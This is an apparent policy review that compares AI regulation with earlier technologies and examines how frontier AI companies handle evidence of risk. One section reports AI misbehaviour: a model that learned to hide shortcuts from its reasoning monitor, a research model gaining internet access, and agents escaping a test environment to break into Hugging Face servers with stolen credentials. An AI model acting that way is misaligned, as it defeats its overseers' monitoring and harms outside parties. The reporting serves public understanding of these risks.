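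James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that the danger was imaginary and that he had been wrong to sign. People who share his view can point to research that the rules held back. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment, and contamination ruined the experiment. A rival team working with Genentech, then a tiny company, assembled its insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human cells. The guidelines placed few restrictions on genes made this way, and Genentech's team made human insulin first. Public alarm had also spread by then, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months.

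Others see Asilomar as a model of prudence, and on the whole they have the better case. In 1974 nobody could rule out the danger, and checking took several years. The delay was also short, since patients were using insulin from bacteria by 1982, and Cambridge later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. The 1976 rules look somewhat too strict in hindsight, but the mistake did little harm because NIH could correct it. Congress considered several bills that would have put similar rules into law. If one had passed, loosening the rules would have required another act of Congress.

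Asilomar may be hard to repeat. Vermeer attributes its success to a small group of researchers who broadly agreed about the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. Researchers agreed much less about editing human embryos, which also raises ethical questions. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Developers ignored it, and Vermeer notes that they included many of the people who had signed it.

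### Encryption export controls

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. As businesses began to want it too, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep reading foreign communications. By the early 1990s, a company could easily get permission to export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

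A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so an attacker trying every possible key has up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, to test. Each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare time on his institution's computers. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long to break.

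Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the users who most worried the NSA could get it anyway. The rules restricted software but not printed pages, so in 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book that anyone abroad could scan. American companies meanwhile lost sales to foreign competitors. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

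The weak encryption stayed in use. To satisfy the rules, engineers had built an "export-grade" option into the protocol that browsers and websites use to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. Many websites never switched it off. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK that exploited it:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network, perhaps in a café, alters the request so that it asks for the export version.
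3. The website replies with a 512-bit key, the longest that the old rules had allowed for this step, and many browsers accept it because of a bug.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change everything that passes.

Keys of this type are much weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of guessing the key. In 2015 that took about half a day and $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of the websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable to the attack, including the NSA's. Two months later another team described Logjam, an attack that forced the same downgrade in a different method of agreeing on keys. Vermeer also connects export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

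This is path dependence like that which the working group finds in the internet's protocols, except that a regulation created it. The flaw lasted 15 years longer than the rule. FREAK and Logjam probably did little direct damage, since browser makers released fixes within weeks and nobody has traced a major theft to either attack. The controls did more harm in the 1990s, when they slowed the use of good encryption inside the United States too.

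These rules were unusual for early rules because they made a protective product worse to help the government's spies. Few people propose anything similar for AI. The case counts mainly against laws that require technical limits in products, since those limits can remain after a legislature repeals the law, whereas a disclosure rule leaves nothing in the product. Vermeer also uses the case to warn about any policy that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

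### The internet policy of 1996 and 1997

The federal government was much more permissive towards online services. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory item on one of its forums because it did not screen what appeared there. Four years later a New York court decided that CompuServe's competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it removed some offensive messages. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits therefore had a reason not to moderate at all.

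Congress removed that reason in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, websites are generally not liable for what their users post, and they can take some posts down without becoming liable for the rest. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright. In July 1997 the Clinton administration took the same approach to online business as a whole. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

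Defenders credit these choices with much of the success of American internet companies. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that Silicon Valley prospered because American law on liability, copyright and privacy was more lenient than the law in Europe and Asia. A review site or an online encyclopedia would have struggled to survive if it had been liable for everything its users posted.

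Critics point to the people who were harmed. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend set up false profiles in his name and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick said he had complained to Grindr many times, but in 2019 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims. Two other legal scholars, Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, have proposed protecting only sites that take reasonable steps against illegal abuse. Privacy protections were also weak. The Federal Trade Commission sampled websites in 2000 and found that only 20% met, even in part, its four basic standards for handling personal data. It asked Congress for a privacy law covering websites in general, but Congress passed no such law in the next two decades.

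It is hard to say how much of the American success came from Section 230. A 2000 directive also protected websites in the European Union, unless they learned of illegal material and left it up. Europe still produced few large platforms, but it also had less venture capital and many more languages. Section 230 probably mattered a lot to sites built on users' posts and much less to online shops.

Section 230 was an early law, passed when most Americans had never been online, although defenders of the policy often describe it as a decision to wait. A rule that shields an industry can become as hard to change as one that restricts it. Companies built their businesses around Section 230, and Congress did not substantially narrow it until 2018, when it made an exception for sex trafficking.

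That matters for proposals to treat AI the same way. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, urged a House working group to consider a pause in AI rules. Vermeer calls the early internet possibly the best case for leaving a technology to the private sector, but notes that nobody saw an overt threat to human life or national security when it began. Vermeer would use it as a model only for AI systems that pose minimal risks.

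### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had strict rules from the start. The United States began requiring a federal licence for civilian reactors in 1954, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened. The Chernobyl disaster later showed that the danger was real. But rules that make a product safer also make it more expensive, and the main alternative to nuclear power was coal, which is also dangerous.

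American reactors became much more expensive to build. The cheapest ones that utilities began in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and others. Those still under construction in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, ended up costing $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. These figures are adjusted for inflation and exclude interest.

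The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, blamed regulators who kept changing the requirements. He reported that new rules in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41% and the piping by 50%. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Delays also added interest. If a new rule holds up a plant for five years after a utility has spent $1 billion on it, interest at 10% a year adds about $610 million.

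In 2020, engineers at MIT found that safety rules were only one of several causes of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987, and that 72% of the rise came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. The two explanations overlap, because a company needs more engineers and supervisors when the rules keep changing. South Korea later built reactors at falling cost while regulating their safety, which suggests that stable rules and repeated designs affect costs more than whether regulation exists. But the Korean figures come from the industry, and in 2012 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates.

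Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, argue that economics did more than fear to stop reactor construction. Inflation, high interest rates and slower growth in demand were hurting utilities well before Three Mile Island. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 nuclear plants they had announced, ordered or begun. The timing is good evidence that the accident did not start the decline. It does not rule out regulation as a cause, since regulation was one reason the plants cost so much.

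In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1, including accidents. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so burning coal instead would kill roughly 190 people a year.

Evidence from actual closures supports this. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants because of safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced nearly all the lost power, and that babies in the places where pollution rose most had lower birth weights. Three other economists estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led to roughly 1,100 deaths a year from dirtier air.

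These figures do not give the death toll of American regulation, because demand for electricity had slowed, so some of the cancelled reactors would not have replaced other plants, and newer coal and gas plants are much cleaner than the ones in the 2007 estimate. The rules also prevented some harm. At Three Mile Island, a thick containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, kept in nearly all the radiation. Still, by the late 1970s some of the additional requirements probably caused more deaths from coal smoke than they prevented, a mistake that regulators will miss if they count only the dangers of the product they regulate.

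### How other researchers use history

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on the arms race, treaties and inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that make the comparison, including a newer group on domestic safety. This group uses nuclear regulators as a model for auditing AI developers, assigning liability and reporting accidents. The review describes the group as quite optimistic, and its account of the lessons does not mention what nuclear regulation cost.

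According to the review, even an analogy that fits poorly can be informative. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Software is much harder to track than uranium, and recognising this difficulty led some researchers to consider controls on computer chips instead. The point is fair, but the review's selection method favours it. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so a paper that only rejected the analogy would not have qualified.

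The nuclear history is also more complicated than several of the reviewed works suggest when they contrast today's disagreement about AI with the world's united reaction to Hiroshima. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Vermeer's choice of analogy depends on the features of the AI system. If the system is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a reasonable guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer recommends building consensus, as the DNA researchers did, and warns against repeating the encryption controls. But governments may not know which kind of system they face until late. Vermeer describes this problem, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge,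 in connection with the internet. By the time people can see a technology's effects, the technology has become hard to change.

RAND (2025) describes a workshop that used history differently. Participants imagined a good future with AI and worked backwards to the steps that could lead there, using historical knowledge to help them picture very large social changes. Such an exercise can produce policy ideas, but it cannot test how likely a danger is.

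### How often alarms prove false

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is a study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Hansen and Tickner presented it again in 2013 in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency series that Guest also relies on. The first volume, from 2001, covered only dangers that governments were slow to address. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

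The researchers searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 environmental and health cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They then checked whether regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and whether later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions. The totals below come from Hansen and Tickner's list of all 88.

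| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators had not acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The swine flu programme of 1976 did the most harm of the four. A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine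 and storing it until the flu reappeared, but the committee never seriously discussed this.

In another case, the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest again. Only the other two cases, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin and a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, involved restrictions on a product, as an AI law would.

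The 88 cases are complaints, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. The share that were false alarms, four out of 88 or about 5%, therefore mainly measures how well those critics chose their examples, rather than how often precaution goes wrong. The share also depends on how 32 unsettled cases are counted. Among another 32 cases, in which Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be clearly real or clearly false, four (12.5%) were false alarms. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and every one proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%.

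The high standard of proof kept many cases in the unsettled group. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. For example, Hansen and Tickner list cyclamate, another sweetener, as unsettled. The United States banned it in 1969 after tests on rats. Scientific reviews in the 1980s found that it did not appear to cause cancer by itself, and Europeans still use it, but the American ban remained.

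Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Some entries support this objection. The study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although controlled trials have found no consistent reaction to the amounts people normally eat. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

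A more basic limitation is that they asked whether a danger existed, not whether the rule against it did more good than harm. A government can overreact to a real risk, as the nuclear case suggests. They also say that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but the saccharin warning lasted from 1977 until 2000. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments missed, but they did not count those dangers.

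The study supports the narrower conclusion that lists of supposed overreactions deserve as much suspicion as lists of ignored warnings. Critics of regulation had decades and a strong motive to find false alarms, yet nearly a third of their examples turned out to be real dangers.

A better method is to start with a set of warnings and check which proved true. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including ones about fluoridated water, DDT and birth control pills, using several decades of hindsight. He then looked for signs visible at the time that could have separated the true warnings from the false, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its main promoters had and how the media covered it. This is closer to what legislators need, because they have to judge a warning before anyone knows the outcome. But 31 is a small sample, and it covers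 hazards that researchers could later check by counting the sick. There seems to be no similar list for general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computing, and the share of warnings about sweeteners and pesticides that proved true may be a poor guide to frontier models.

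## Frontier AI companies: how they handle evidence of risk

Mazur tried to tell true health warnings from false ones partly by looking at who had raised them. Some of the loudest warnings about frontier AI come from the companies that build the models, whereas the cigarette makers of the 1950s and Exxon in the 1990s cast doubt on the dangers of their products. How well the comparison with those industries holds depends on whether AI companies know more than outsiders, withhold what they know, deny the danger, and shape research and lawmaking. Up to December 2026, AI companies closely resemble those industries in their private knowledge and political influence, but only weakly in denying the gravest risks. The resemblance in secrecy varies a great deal from company to company.

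### What the companies know and what they publish

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. Outside researchers could not have produced the figure because only OpenAI has the conversations.

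Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper on industry influence that technology companies are more likely than older industries to come across evidence of harm in the course of ordinary work, because many digital products constantly collect data on their users. A cigarette maker had to decide to run an experiment on smoke. Confidentiality agreements generally bind the technology company scientists who see such evidence. AI developers also control access to their unreleased models. University researchers proved that smoking causes lung cancer without the industry's help, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission, which only some developers give.

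The best measure of how much the companies share is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 indicators covering matters such as training data, computing power, safety testing and effects on society. The California report cited the 2024 edition, in which developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported a sharp fall in the overall average the next year:

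| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages exaggerate the swings. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in reports the researchers had requested. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and scored some secretive companies for the first time. The stricter test could account for all the points lost between the two editions by Amazon (two), Anthropic (five) and Google (six), but probably not for the larger losses by OpenAI (14) and Meta (29). Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in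 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has fewer frontier secrets to protect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that they shared nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them.

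A low score shows that a company disclosed little, which is different from hiding a known harm. Many of the points concern training data, labour and energy, and companies have ordinary reasons to withhold this information, such as copyright lawsuits and competition. Most companies publish some results of tests for dangerous abilities, but these are hard for outsiders to check. Companies often give few details of their methods, and none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

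### Test results that count against the companies

Some commenters on the working group's draft called AI companies more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They noted that AI companies publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models, release some models openly and set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recorded this view without adopting it and maintained that only time would tell.

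The commenters had a good case, and much of the evidence for it is in the California report itself. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added them to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that they were needed. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The California report relied heavily on such statements to show that the risks had grown since the veto of SB 1047, whereas the Surgeon General's committee had nothing comparable from the cigarette companies in 1964.

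These reports also advertise what a model can do, so a sceptic may discount them. It is harder to see what a company gains by publishing its own mistakes, as Google did in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to this written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which made cheating harder to detect. OpenAI researchers had warned in 2025 that this kind of training could teach models to conceal their intentions, and the California report cites their work.

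OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more alarming failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. It has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

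A disclosure is better evidence of candour when nobody else would have discovered the problem. Google's disclosure of its training error clearly meets this standard. OpenAI's disclosure of an earlier incident is weaker evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep this quiet, because the victim was another business. The September pause falls somewhere between the two, since it happened inside the company but many employees must have noticed it.

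Outsiders also cannot count the test results that companies do not publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same problem with Facebook, whose employees reported that banning certain accounts had reduced hate speech. The researchers know of no published research by the company on a measure that failed, although it has presumably tried some. Companies can also avoid bad results by testing less. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Requiring companies to publish their results would not fix this, because a rushed test may produce nothing worth publishing.

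### Staff who talk to outsiders

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to agree not to reveal that the agreement existed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although this could have cost him $2 million. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. This is one of the closest parallels to tobacco in the AI industry's record, because the people best able to describe a danger had a large financial reason to keep quiet and the public could not know about it.

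OpenAI's treatment of its staff became an issue again in autumn 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. The fullest account of the dispute is an Associated Press story of 9 October, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

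OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports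 that all three say the company punished them for being outspoken.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to make an investigation more thorough, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against people who annoy it. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was. Still, no cigarette company in the 1950s invited in an outside assessor, as OpenAI did with METR, which published a detailed report in late August. But an outside assessor depends on employees who will answer awkward questions. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI was entitled to dismiss them.

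California's SB 53 might not have helped the OpenAI whistleblowers. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI later said that its pause in training had ended on 1 October. Either the legislators meant some other restriction or they did not know that the pause was over, which would be an example of information asymmetry.

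### Whether the companies deny the danger

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their statement contrasts sharply with the reassurances in the cigarette makers' "Frank Statement" of 1954.

Unlike the cigarette makers after the Plaza Hotel meeting, the companies have also not agreed to protect one another. People who left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic, which still competes on its reputation for safety. In August 2025 the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

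Doubts about the danger come more often from investors, some legislators and a minority of prominent researchers. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that talk of AI's marginal risks still rested largely on "research questions and hypotheticals". They also ask readers to guess which of three statements came from the AI debate and which came from older debates over tobacco and climate change. The strikingly similar wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also ask for more evidence when they do need it, and the one statement about AI came from members of Congress rather than a company.

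Critics disagree about what the companies' own warnings mean. Guest believes that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. Much of Guest's argument concerns the belief that these machines are intelligent, so the deception would be overselling the product rather than hiding its dangers. There is some evidence of overselling. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking, not the version it released. But showing that a company knowingly misled people about the technology as a whole requires evidence that its staff privately believed something else. Historians have such evidence for tobacco, such as Alan Rodgman's memos. Guest relies mainly on the record of other industries and on AI companies' funding of research, which are grounds for suspicion but not proof.

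Other critics see the warnings themselves as the trick. Some say they are marketing, because a product that could end the world must also be powerful enough to do routine work for businesses. Others say they distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular claim is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, here by persuading governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with dangerous models. Hiscott describes a milder form, in which regulators may rely on industry leaders for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight because they seem to be the only people who can solve the problem.

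Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, calls the marketing, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping invent deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in equity.

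Alexander also shows that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk of superintelligence. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

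These dates are very strong evidence that the companies did not invent the warnings to sell their products. The survey is also useful, though it measures how common the worry is, not whether it is justified, and many academics have received industry money at some point. Alexander's example of a dissenter, Yann LeCun, is also evidence against a simple account of motives. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

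However, early sincerity does not refute Hiscott's milder version, because a person can believe a warning and still use it to win favourable treatment, perhaps without noticing. The companies' requests to legislators are better evidence of whether this is happening than their leaders' beliefs in 2013.

### Lobbying and elections

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a federal agency to license the most capable models. Licensing is a good way to keep out small competitors, so his proposal fits the theory of regulatory capture, but OpenAI's other lobbying fits it much less well. A month later *Time* reported that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models and would have spared most of its smaller rivals. In March 2025 it asked the White House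 for relief from state AI laws.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which a company seeking rules to crush its competitors should have welcomed. Its record looks more like that of a company that takes the danger seriously in general but resists most of the specific duties that would cost it money. Oil companies have behaved similarly in recent years, endorsing a carbon tax in principle while opposing particular climate bills. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year.

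OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent far more, about $24 million in 2024, but that covered other issues as well as AI. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The committee favours a single national policy over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored one of the state bills that the California report cites. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

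The industry is therefore spending on both sides, though the side that wants fewer state rules has had much more money, at least at the start.

Companies may also influence regulators by supplying most of the technical information they use, a problem scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They began with 13,698 comments, removed short submissions, mass mailings and material they could not process, and used a language model to extract citations from the remaining 2,664. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses offered less evidence than those from other groups. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

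This is evidence against one route of influence, but citing fewer papers than a university does not mean a company has less influence. Tran and colleagues say that comments alone do not seem to be a means of information capture. A company with good lobbyists has less need to put its best arguments in a public file. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

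### Industry money in research

Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Guest relies on the same study, as do Casper and colleagues, so the three sources do not independently confirm its findings. The study's standard is also broad, since a professor who once had a summer internship at Google counts the same as one whose whole laboratory is funded by Google.

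More detailed figures exist for research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. Three of these companies also develop advanced AI models, and X has merged with a fourth developer, xAI. The main results were:

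| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one tie that journal rules would cover | 49% |
| Papers in which a reader could identify a tie | 20% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a tie anyway | 42% |
| Individual authors with a tie | 21% |
| Academic editors with a tie | 34% |
| Named peer reviewers with a tie | 30% |

The first figure is high partly because papers have several authors. If 21% of authors have ties and each paper draws four authors at random, 61% of papers will have at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.79⁴). The concentration of ties is more striking. The most connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Their papers also drew about twice as much attention as independent ones. After including editors and an estimate for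 anonymous reviewers, the researchers estimated that about 80% of papers had some industry connection.

Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, which directs it to the product. The researchers could not show that company money caused this split. Industry ties are not in themselves a bias, and companies have data that good researchers want.

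Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give an example of how the choice of statistical standard can matter. Meta's researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as real if a result that strong would occur by chance less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration with academics studied people who left Facebook before the 2020 election and found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump. A result like that would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. They judged it not significant because 7.6% was above their 5% threshold, but it would have met the 10% standard used for well-being. The correction was good practice, so the fault lies in the loose test for benefits. Still, a reader of both papers would get a more favorable picture of Facebook than if both had used the same standard.

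The California report's authors face similar questions. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policies involving heavy commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the working group, had co-founded World Labs, and Percy Liang of Stanford had co-founded Together AI. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research, Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded a company called :probabl. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name any.

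The charge was fair. A legislator reading an article about how much evidence regulation requires should not have to search the web for these ties, even though anyone could have found them that way. The expanded version in *Science* in July 2025 did much better. It listed company ties for eight of its 20 authors, including Li, Stoica and Liang, and also disclosed that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another leader of the working group, sat on the board of Inflection AI. It listed nothing for Pineau, who had left Meta by then, or for Varoquaux.

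Two of the working group's three leaders had a role in an AI company. Their conclusions don't show an obvious bias towards the industry, since they recommended that AI companies disclose more and let outsiders check their claims. The 2024 article was more convenient for companies that wanted to delay. Nobody can tell from one report what a group without such ties would have written, which is why journals ask authors to disclose them. The Transparency Index is a better model of disclosure. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, and the paper explains that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

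### The "Big Tobacco moment"

Lawsuits opened the cigarette companies' files, and some lawyers and politicians expect them to open technology companies' files too. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey applied the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" to social media in March 2026, after courts had begun to hold the platforms responsible for harm to children. Verdicts against social media companies had reached $375 million.

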